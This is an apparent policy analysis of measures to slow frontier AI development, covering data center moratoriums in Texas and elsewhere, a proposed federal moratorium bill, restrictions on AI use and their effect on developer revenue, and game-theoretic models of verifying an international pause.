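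Texas matters more, because so much of the industry wants to build there. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had courted AI investment, ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection to the Texas grid. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) states that regulators must finish the audit before any of these projects moves forward. They must collect information on tax breaks, power and water sources, ownership and effects on the community, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. The order sets no minimum size, but Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects* (2026) infers a minimum of about 75 MW from the projects the order mentions.

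The Texas pause covers more than 1,800 projects. The state's grid operator was evaluating over 474 gigawatts of connection requests at the time, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. Texas's record demand is about 85 gigawatts. In April, when requests stood at 410 gigawatts, SemiAnalysis judged that 311 gigawatts would never be built. An audit that removed such requests could even help serious developers by leaving fewer projects ahead of them in the queue.

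Counts of local limits on data centers range from more than 300 to more than 530, partly because some trackers include any restriction and others only moratoriums. Heatmap News counted over 530 restrictive local laws in 42 states, nearly 190 of them since June 1, according to The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback*. Many are in places with no data center projects to stop. For example, four Indiana counties passed moratoriums when they had no data centers, and SemiAnalysis knew of only early-stage plans there.

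The limits have begun to reach places that matter to the industry. In October, Oregon's governor asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium. The same month, a Virginia senator proposed a three-year halt to new data centers in Virginia, which has more of them than any other state. Memphis, where Musk's xAI built its first giant data center, considered a one-year moratorium but chose a short pause, according to Building Design+Construction's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026).

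### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) on March 25, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version (H.R. 9442) in June. The Senate bill would ban the construction of new data centers and upgrades to existing AI data centers from the day of enactment, according to LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026). The ban would last until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI, with rules on safety, jobs, utility costs, pollution and labor standards. If Congress couldn't agree on those rules, the ban would stay in place indefinitely.

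The bill would also restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, as W.Media's *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026) reports. The state measures have no such restriction, and if a state refuses a data center, its chips can go to Ohio or Malaysia. The federal bill would make it much harder for American developers to move their work abroad.

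Few members of Congress have signed on. The House version had nine co-sponsors in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). But the same week, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also called for a national moratorium. His committee has jurisdiction over the bill, and he is the obvious candidate to chair the committee when Democrats take control in January. Both versions expire with the current Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Overcoming a Senate filibuster would then take 60 votes, and overriding a veto by Trump, who opposes slowing AI, would take two-thirds of both houses. The bill looks unlikely to pass before 2029 unless a disaster changes many minds.

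### How many months the limits cost

According to a SemiAnalysis audit summarized by Tom's Hardware, moratoriums are likely to hold up 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 38 gigawatts due in 2027. For a rough upper limit on the delay, we can assume that if the limits hold up some percentage of one year's new capacity, frontier developers permanently lose that percentage of their total compute. The earlier formula, with compute doubling every six months, then gives the delay. In the second row, we convert Data Center Watch's $130 billion into capacity using the cost of the Saline project, about $11 billion per gigawatt for a planned 1.4 gigawatts.

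| Capacity lost | Share of the 38 gigawatts due in 2027 | Delay in compute (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 gigawatts (SemiAnalysis's estimate) | 6% | 0.5 |
| 11 gigawatts (all projects blocked or delayed in early 2026) | 30% | 3 |
| 21 gigawatts (everything planned in moratorium areas) | 55% | 7 |

The first row is the most realistic, and it amounts to a loss of one to two and a half weeks of AI progress after allowing for better algorithms. The other two are extreme cases that put several years' worth of projects into one year and assume that none of them moves or gets built late. All three rows also overstate the loss because developers keep the data centers they already have.

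Local limits also take effect slowly. Because four years pass between securing land and delivering a data center, a refusal in 2026 mostly removes capacity that would have opened in 2028 or later. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reports that about 60 gigawatts are already under construction, and 40 campuses account for more than 24 gigawatts that should open in 2027. If Kokotajlo is right that AI research will be fully automated around the end of 2028, most of the compute used for it will come from buildings that local opponents can no longer stop.

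A national moratorium would do far more, but how much depends on whether it also stops work on those unfinished buildings. Suppose a law stopped that work in early 2027 but let developers replace old chips with new ones. Epoch AI has estimated that the best chips perform about 40 percent more calculations per watt each year. With a fixed supply of electricity, compute could grow about 1.4-fold a year instead of fourfold, and after two years a developer's compute would be about 18 months behind where it would otherwise have been. The delay would be longer if the law also banned upgrades, though developers could shorten it by taking chips and power from other users.

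If a moratorium spared everything under construction, compute would keep growing through 2028 and then level off. This resembles the AI Futures Model's freeze at the start of 2029, which lengthened the last stretch to superintelligence much more than it postponed automated software engineering. For people who want most of the delay late in takeoff, this moratorium might be nearly as good as one that also stopped current projects, and it would be easier to pass.

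### Why training is the last thing to suffer

A developer that gets less power than it planned for can choose which uses of compute to cut. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), a summary of an interview with a SemiAnalysis analyst, reports that training still used most of AI's electricity in January. Suppose a developer uses 55 percent of its compute for training and research and 45 percent to serve customers. If it loses 6 percent of the total, it can protect training and research by cutting the compute that serves customers by 13 percent, for instance with tighter limits on free accounts. If it loses 20 percent, the same approach would require a 44 percent cut. The developer would lose a lot of income and would probably have to cut some training as well.

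Developers can also put training runs wherever power and permits are easiest to get, because customers don't need to be nearby.

Blocking a data center slows AI only if the developer has chips to put in it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect that memory and processors could replace power as the tightest constraint in 2027 and 2028. If so, a county that refuses a data center would hardly reduce the world's compute, because the same chips would go into a building somewhere else. Permit limits would slow AI most if chip production grew faster than developers could find sites to install and power the chips.

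### On-site gas and other workarounds

Many developers now supply their own electricity instead of waiting for the grid. SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints* forecasts that the United States will add 21 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2026 and 84 in 2030, and that on-site generation will power well over half of the new sites from 2028. The firm found that the shortage of large turbines was much easier to overcome than many people had feared. Buyers typically pay 10 to 15 percent in advance for a place in the manufacturers' queue, which favors the richest companies.

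Some companies instead finance power plants through a utility. Meta is paying for the construction and operation of a dedicated plant in a deal with the utility Entergy. To build faster, Meta is using tents that it hopes to finish in six months, and xAI converted an old warehouse. American developers have also begun to buy transformers from Chinese manufacturers, though few admit it.

A developer that generates power on site avoids the utility but still needs gas, an air permit and often a pipeline, and the New Mexico project ran into trouble with all three. State environmental agencies may therefore gain influence over AI as developers leave the grid. Neighbors who fought a data center over its effect on their electricity bills may also end up with a gas plant beside it.

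### Bills, water and noise

The main objection to treating these limits as AI policy is that most supporters want something other than safer AI. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* cites polls in which the most common worries are the environment, costs and having a large technology company's facility nearby. A developer can address each worry by paying for its own power, recycling its water and sharing money with the town, none of which makes its AI safer. New York's order tells state officials to write guidance for negotiating such payments. The pause will end when the state finishes its review, regardless of what AI systems can do by then.

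Limits on data centers are also a crude way to control what they are used for. A 50 MW threshold applies equally to a site for video streaming and one for training frontier models, and a frontier developer can usually outbid a hospital or a university for the remaining capacity.

Supporters can reply that these are the restraints that exist. Moratoriums already have legal force and backing from both parties, while no American law yet sets a pace for frontier AI. The motives for moratoriums are also more mixed than the polls suggest. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the federal bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity", and only some of its conditions concern utility bills or pollution.

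The reply is stronger as a point about politics than about time, since the limits in force delay frontier developers by a few weeks at most. They do give states bargaining power, because developers badly want permits. A state could require outside safety audits or reports of large training runs before it permits the largest sites, although the companies would probably challenge such conditions in court. So far the states with pauses have asked mainly about electricity, water and money.

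## Restricting the use of AI to reduce money for training

People who can't limit chips or data centers might still limit the income that pays for them. If the law allowed fewer uses of AI, developers would sell less, investors would expect smaller profits, developers would buy fewer chips, and training would slow. Each step is plausible, but much of the effect can be lost between steps. At first, a restriction could even speed up research, because developers could run experiments on chips that had been serving customers.

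### Who pays for the chips

OpenAI still depends on investors. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). That loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares and differs from the cash it spent. In the first quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion but used only about $3.7 billion in cash, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reported. Investors cover the shortfall because they expect much higher sales later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 31 times its annualized third-quarter sales.

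Anthropic comes much closer to covering its own costs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it had an operating loss of only $567 million, and made a profit before share-based pay and charitable donations.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
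| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Money in reserve | More than $73 billion (first quarter) | $146.6 billion, including a credit line (September) |

The revenue figures may not be fully comparable. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts as revenue everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI, at least before 2026, counted a fifth of such payments.

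The large technology companies can pay for AI with income from their other businesses. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending this year at nearly $700 billion. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Before that, advertising, online retail and their other businesses had brought in enough to cover the spending. Google and Meta also train frontier models, so a restriction that hurt OpenAI and Anthropic might mainly help Google and Meta catch up.

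### From lost sales to lost chips

Developers' sales are growing so fast that they can soon replace a one-time loss. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion. At that rate, losing 20 percent of sales would set revenue back by 2.4 months. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. At Anthropic's third-quarter growth rate, losing all of that income would set its revenue back by about two weeks.

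Developers also don't need the revenue before they order the chips. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction program when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing the program. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years, and about $15.2 billion pays for data centers. Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip loans if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centers.

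Lenders charge more for riskier loans. They wanted 8.5 percent interest on the part of the chip loans without Broadcom's support, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest supported part, though some of that difference is because the supported lenders also get repaid first. If a new law raised borrowing costs by the same 2.75 points, interest on a $38 billion, one-gigawatt data center would rise by about $1 billion a year. That might stop the weakest projects. To stop most of them, a restriction would have to convince lenders that AI companies might never earn enough to repay their debts. A broad law with no end date might do this before sales fell.

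Existing contracts delay the effect further. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. It could give up some compute sooner, because it spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term rentals, about half of its compute bill (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). But Anthropic wouldn't have to give up anything for a while, because its $146.6 billion in reserves would cover two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter level even if it sold nothing.

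AI capability also depends only loosely on revenue. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. Some of those firms have rich parent companies, and all can learn from American work. A developer at the frontier has nobody to copy, so losing income would probably slow it more than the Chinese example suggests.

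### Bans, contracts, boycotts and taxes

Lawmakers have usually restricted AI to protect particular people. In August 2025, for example, Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy. Such bans affect a small part of the market. Rules for children may cost developers even less, because many users bring in little money. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI subsidizes hundreds of millions of non-paying ChatGPT users. Excluding some of them could save the company money and free its chips for other work.

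A ban on one use also does little to reduce a developer's revenue if other customers are waiting to buy. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, seemed to be growing much faster than supply. If a state forbade lawyers to use a model, its developer could sell the same capacity to engineers.

Italy briefly banned a whole product, ChatGPT. Its privacy regulator acted at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that bypass internet blocks rose. The study didn't measure OpenAI's income, but it suggests that many people will evade a ban on a service they find useful.

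Union contracts can restrict AI across an industry without a law. The contract Hollywood writers won after their 2023 strike bars studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts and from requiring writers to use it. Writers may still use AI if the studio agrees. The contract protects pay and credit, but scripts are a tiny market for a frontier developer. Contracts covering programmers would matter far more, though few programmers in the United States belong to unions.

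Governments can also refuse to buy AI services. In February 2026, during a dispute over military uses of AI, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Anthropic's annualized revenue still rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May. The order may have cost Anthropic some sales, but growth elsewhere was far larger. A boycott by large companies could reduce revenue more, since Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of it.

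The same dispute led to a consumer boycott of OpenAI, which had made its own agreement with the Pentagon. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent in one day. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Some of the customers who left OpenAI had moved to another frontier developer, which does nothing to slow the industry. To reduce training, a boycott would have to cover all the frontier developers and last for years.

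A tax on AI use could cover every company and every paying customer. Its effect depends on who pays. If developers raise prices, some customers leave, which frees up chips. If developers absorb the tax, their income falls while their chips stay busy, which is the outcome supporters of the revenue argument should want. OpenAI recently cut prices after business customers became cautious and moved some tasks to cheaper Chinese models, which suggests that developers might have to absorb much of the tax. A 10 percent tax that OpenAI and Anthropic fully absorbed would have taken about $2.7 billion from them in the third quarter.

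A tax on American AI services alone is a bad idea because it would send customers to Chinese companies. Taxing customer use also makes research a more attractive use of chips relative to serving customers. A tax on all frontier compute, including research, would avoid favoring research in this way.

### The case for requiring more use

The AI Futures Project's proposal would require developers to use a minimum share of their compute to serve customers, which would promote the use of AI rather than restrict it. Chips serving customers can't train new models at the same time. Developers would keep earning money during the slowdown, so they would have less reason to resist the rule. Customers would also get more benefit from existing models.

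IFP's conditional plan would also steer chips toward customers. IFP wants any policy to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably to speed it up. It objects to a broad ban on data centers partly because a ban would also take away compute for solving other problems.

A strict limit on the share of compute used for capability research could sharply reduce that research even if the developer sold more to customers and bought more chips with the income. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute raised the share serving customers from 45 to 70 percent, sold all the extra capacity at the old price, and expanded its total compute in proportion to sales. It would then have 156 units. If the rule left only 5 percent for capability research, that research would get 7.8 units, down from 50. The extra income would become dangerous mainly when the rule ended, because the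 developer could then move a larger stock of chips back to research.

### When a restriction slows research

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and, as in Gan's model, gives 50 to capability research, 5 to safety research and 45 to customers. Anthropic's division in 2025 was fairly similar. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers.

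If a law then cuts customer use and revenue by 20 percent, and the developer can't find other buyers, 9 units of compute become free. If they all go to capability research, its compute rises from 50 to 59 units, or by 18 percent. Under Gan's square-root rule, research speeds up by about 9 percent. This result applies in the short run, while the amount of compute is fixed.

In the long run, lower revenue means fewer new chips. Whether research slows depends on whether the developer loses more compute than the law freed:

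research slows if (percentage of compute lost / percentage of revenue lost) > customers' share of compute.

In this example, customers' share is 45 percent. If a 20 percent fall in revenue eventually reduces total compute by 20 percent, the ratio is 1 and research slows. If it reduces compute by only 5 percent, the ratio is 0.25 and research stays faster than it would have been without the law.

The table shows how long the change takes if compute normally quadruples every year and contracts fix the first 12 months of purchases. It compares what happens if the developer then cuts its purchases by the full 20 percent, by 10 percent, or not at all. Each figure is the compute for capability research as a percentage of what it would have been without the law.

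| Months after the law | Purchases fall 20% | Purchases fall 10% | Purchases don't fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 118% | 118% | 118% |
| 18 | 98% | 108% | 118% |
| 24 | 88% | 103% | 118% |
| 36 | 81% | 99% | 118% |

Even in the first column, the developer is ahead for the first 17 months. By the square-root rule, its total research since the law began stays above normal until about month 27. If AI research is on track to be fully automated at the end of 2028, as Kokotajlo expects, a law passed now could bring that date slightly closer. If the developer could cut its purchases immediately, the break-even point would come after about 10 months instead.

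The revenue argument is therefore strongest for a broad restriction that starts several years before the dangerous period and that investors expect to last. The opposite view seems right for a restriction that starts during takeoff.

Some chips can't easily switch to research, which weakens a little the argument that restricting the use of AI would free chips for research. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI notes that developers may not control the compute behind such sales, so if use were restricted, the cloud company might sell that compute to someone else.

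A government could also limit research compute before it restricted the use of AI, so that companies couldn't switch the freed chips to research. Companies would then have to leave those chips idle or use them for safety work, and the lost income would reduce their later purchases. But a government that could already limit research compute would have much less need to restrict use.

### What people would lose

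A restriction on use takes benefits away immediately, while any delay in training comes later. In Gan's model, the value customers receive rises with the square root of the compute that serves them, so cutting that compute by 20 percent reduces the value by about 11 percent. This assumption is reasonable if people give up their least useful requests first, but a ban on AI in medicine or teaching could remove some of the most valuable uses along with the harmful ones.

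Restricting use would also give people less experience of AI. Users find faults that a developer's own tests miss, and voters who have used a system can better judge claims about it. The AI Futures Project's proposed nine-month wait before developers use a model for research would give customers access first. Use bans do the opposite, because they restrict customers but not developers' internal work.

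IFP warns that a wide gap between internal and public models could give one company great economic power, or a large advantage in hacking and persuasion. It calls these risks speculative, but they are still a reason to be careful with rules that reduce public access without limiting research. A developer barred from selling its best model to doctors or lawyers could still use it to build the next one, and outsiders would have to rely on the company to report problems.

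## Whether partial measures lead to a global halt or replace it

People who want AI development halted worldwide have to consider both how long a partial measure would delay it and whether the measure would make a worldwide halt more or less likely. A national pause or a system of audits could be the first stage of a halt, or it could satisfy enough voters and officials that nobody pushes for anything stronger.

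### What partial measures could build

In Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement before either seriously regulates its own companies. The AI Futures Project now suggests that it may be more realistic for American rules to come first and an international agreement to grow out of them. Even if China didn't follow at first, American officials would have learned how to run such a system by the time China was ready to talk.

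Carlsmith uses "building the brakes" to describe governments preparing to slow AI down before they have decided to do it. He thinks political will could change drastically as AI starts to transform people's lives, and points to the Second World War, when the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people. He also argues that a country's rival is more likely to cooperate if the country visibly does its part.

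MIRI wants a halt and much of the same preparation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by its Technical Governance Team, proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI on demand. The team thinks even people who see no need for a halt should want the ability to call one. But it considers every course that doesn't end in a halt unacceptably dangerous, including light regulation of private companies. It expects that the halt might have to last decades. By that standard, a partial measure is worth having if it adds to the Off Switch. PauseAI, a campaign group, directly asks for an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful models.

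Preparation matters most if leaders decide on a halt in a crisis, because they might have only weeks to arrange it and would have to use whatever inspectors, satellites and monitoring devices they already had. The AI Futures Project warns that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while, because neither could prove what its chips were doing.

Only some of what a country builds for domestic rules would work in a treaty. The countries signing it would have to agree on the auditors. They would also need stronger checks. A domestic auditor can rely on courts, whistleblowers and software checks, since a company is unlikely to tamper with the hardware in its own data centers. A government might well do so, so a treaty would need devices that are harder to tamper with, such as taps on the network cables between chips. A domestic program that tests these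 devices early would help a later treaty more than one that relies on company paperwork.

### How they could take its place

A weak rule can also use up the political will needed for a stronger one. Legislators have little time for any one subject, and a law that took two years to pass gives them a reason to move on. Companies can cite it as proof that AI is already regulated. The AI Futures Project sees this danger in the rule it favors most, a ceiling on risk, which could crowd out rules that are harder to manipulate if it is poorly run.

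Carlsmith worries that badly designed restraint could cause a backlash or turn AI safety into a partisan issue without making anyone safer. Advocates of AI safety may also become involved in other groups' disputes, such as those over data centers, and lose those groups' support once they have won what they wanted.

None of these people claims that partial measures always replace stronger ones. Whether they do depends on how voters and governments respond, and there is some evidence about both.

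### The carbon tax experiments

In six experiments with about 4,400 people, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested whether a mild policy reduces support for a strong one (*Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, 2019). The strong policy was a carbon tax, set at $40 a ton in the first experiment. The mild one was a "nudge" that would enroll households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

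In the first three experiments, some people could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. The last three mainly compared people who decided on the tax first with people who decided on the nudge first. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the nudge had no effect.

| Experiment | Support for the tax alone or first | Support with the nudge available or first | p-value |
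|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 70% | 55% | 0.03 |
| 1B, costs of the tax played down | 72% | 63% | 0.07 |
| 1B, costs of the tax stressed | 46% | 38% | 0.11 |
| 2, costs stressed | 45% | 26% | Below 0.001 |
| 3A | 61% | 43% | Below 0.001 |
| 3B, graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% | 0.001 |
| 4 | 70% | 60% | 0.06 |

Support fell in all seven comparisons, by 8 to 19 percentage points, though three of the drops were not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. One of those three, the first row of experiment 1B, repeated 1A exactly with more people and found a little over half the effect. Pooling the climate experiments gives an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to moderate. Support fell even among the policy graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy.

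In experiment 2, a nudge to save for retirement left support for the carbon tax at 44 percent, so people weren't simply reluctant to approve two policies at once. A nudge seems to have reduced support only when it offered an easier solution to the same problem.

Experiment 4 also tested a remedy. When the researchers told people how little the nudge would reduce emissions, support for the tax rose from 60 to 72 percent, and support for the nudge hardly changed. Advocates of a partial AI measure could likewise say how many weeks or months it would gain, and they would probably lose few supporters by doing so.

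The experiments measured answers to hypothetical questions within a few minutes. They don't show what happens over several years, when a real policy creates an agency, trains its staff and gives some companies a reason to want their rivals regulated too. The nudge also cost almost nothing, whereas many partial AI measures are expensive and would seem less like an easy substitute for a halt.

### Nuclear tests and the ozone layer

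In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been discussing a complete ban since 1958 but could not agree on inspections. Distant instruments could detect most tests above ground, but telling a small underground test from an earthquake might require a visit to the site. The Soviet Union offered two or three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. Once the three countries left underground tests out, they finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

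A treaty against all nuclear tests followed only in 1996, and it is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. More than two-thirds of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after 1963, nearly all of them underground. The 1963 partial ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which public anger had mainly been about, but it did much less to slow the development of weapons. President Kennedy had won his military chiefs' support for the ban by promising them a vigorous program of underground tests. In 1991 other members tried to amend the partial ban into a complete one, but each of the three original parties had a veto, and the United States made clear that it would use its own.

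The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also began with partial limits. Its members agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Every country eventually joined.

Several differences help explain why only the ozone agreement tightened quickly:

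| | Partial Test Ban | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the first step reduced | Fallout, more than weapons development | The harmful chemicals themselves |
| How members could tighten it | By amendment, with three vetoes | By a qualified majority, binding on all, for chemicals already covered |
| Scheduled scientific reviews | None | At least every four years |
| Substitutes for the banned activity | None the military accepted | New chemicals, often from the same manufacturers |
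| Penalty for staying out | None | Restrictions on trade in the chemicals |

Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's view that environmental treaties work when their terms give countries a reason to join and comply. The ozone treaty did this through its trade rules, and later through a fund that helped poorer countries pay for substitutes.

Frontier AI resembles nuclear testing in the ways that are hardest to change. Governments see it as a source of power, nothing else offers quite the same advantage, and secret research into algorithms is even harder to detect than a small underground explosion. But lawmakers can choose what the first step reduces and how easily they can tighten it. A license required only to release a model is rather like the test ban, because it removes the danger the public can see and lets the work continue inside the company. A minimum share of compute for safety research,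 or a cap that regulators can lower without a new law, is more like the ozone treaty.

### Why an agreement can run out of time

A partial measure also affects how well a later agreement would hold. In Gan's model of a joint pause, both countries stop improving capabilities, but their stocks of chips keep growing. The later the follower secretly resumes, the less time it needs to reach the leader's frozen level, because it has more chips. It would need 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months if it resumed two years later, even though the visible gap between the two countries would not have changed.

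To see when this breaks the agreement, let C be what a country gains if both comply, R what it gets if both race, and B what it gets from a secret breakout that nobody answers in time. Inspectors discover a breakout at an average rate of m per month, and the other country must learn of it within w months to respond. The cheater escapes discovery for that long with probability e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

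e^(−mw) × (B − R) ≤ C − R,

which means

m ≥ ln[(B − R) / (C − R)] / w.

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, C is 2.5, B is 3.2 and R is 1, so the level of monitoring, m, must be at least 0.383/w, where w is the window in months. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can't exceed 0.056. Both limits can be met only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

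| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement can hold through month 18.9, or only through month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its own program after an alarm. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold at least through month 31.8. The example stops there because a breakout would no longer have time to succeed before the 36-month pause is scheduled to end. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't sustain an agreement at all.

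In this example, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to deter cheating, because a country that is caught loses most of what it would have gained. However, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, and a government that feared extinction would want a much higher chance of catching it.

The dates depend heavily on the values of C, B and R, which Gan made up. They also assume that a temporary lead is worth having in itself, since in this scenario the leader could still restart on schedule and finish first. With the much higher risks from Gan's takeoff scenario, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that nobody would believe the leader's threat to restart. The general point, that growing chip stocks leave less and less time to respond, is more reliable than any of these dates.

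### Measures that change the gap

The agreement lasts less time between countries that are more alike. If the follower gets 41 percent of its initial progress from copying instead of 81 percent, and does more of its own research, the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. Between countries with equal capability and compute, its duration depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a secret program would need the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, the agreement can last 12.4 months. If six months' progress is enough, the agreement can't start.

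This is a serious problem for a plan to pause alone first and negotiate later. In the main example, a unilateral pause of about five months is enough to cut the follower's catch-up time below the 6.9 months that an agreement requires. The leader would then have shown good faith but given up much of the time it needs to detect cheating. Running at half speed for long enough has nearly the same effect, reducing the catch-up time to 6.8 months by the earlier estimate.

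Export controls and better security work in the other direction, though Gan's model doesn't include the resentment that export controls cause.

Slower growth in chips helps a pause last longer without favoring either country. We calculate from Gan's equations that, if the decisive lead is 12 months of progress, an agreement between two equal rivals can last about 28 months when compute doubles every 12 months during the pause, rather than 12 months when it doubles every six. If compute didn't grow at all, the time to respond would not shrink. A joint limit on chip production, or on new data centers in both countries, would therefore make a later halt easier to sustain, even if it barely slowed AI before then.

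Cheaper monitoring helps in every version of the model. At half the original cost, the leader could start an agreement even with a follower that had equal compute and was six months behind, though by the same equations the agreement would last only about five months. Safety research can also extend an agreement if both countries commit to the same amount and inspectors can verify it. Cooperation then becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the agreement in the main example lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9.

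If a worldwide halt is the goal, the order of the measures matters. Audits, monitoring devices and limits on chip growth can begin years ahead without using up much of the US lead. A full national pause uses up that lead quickly, so the United States would do better to open talks with China before the pause begins than to wait until the pause is nearly over.
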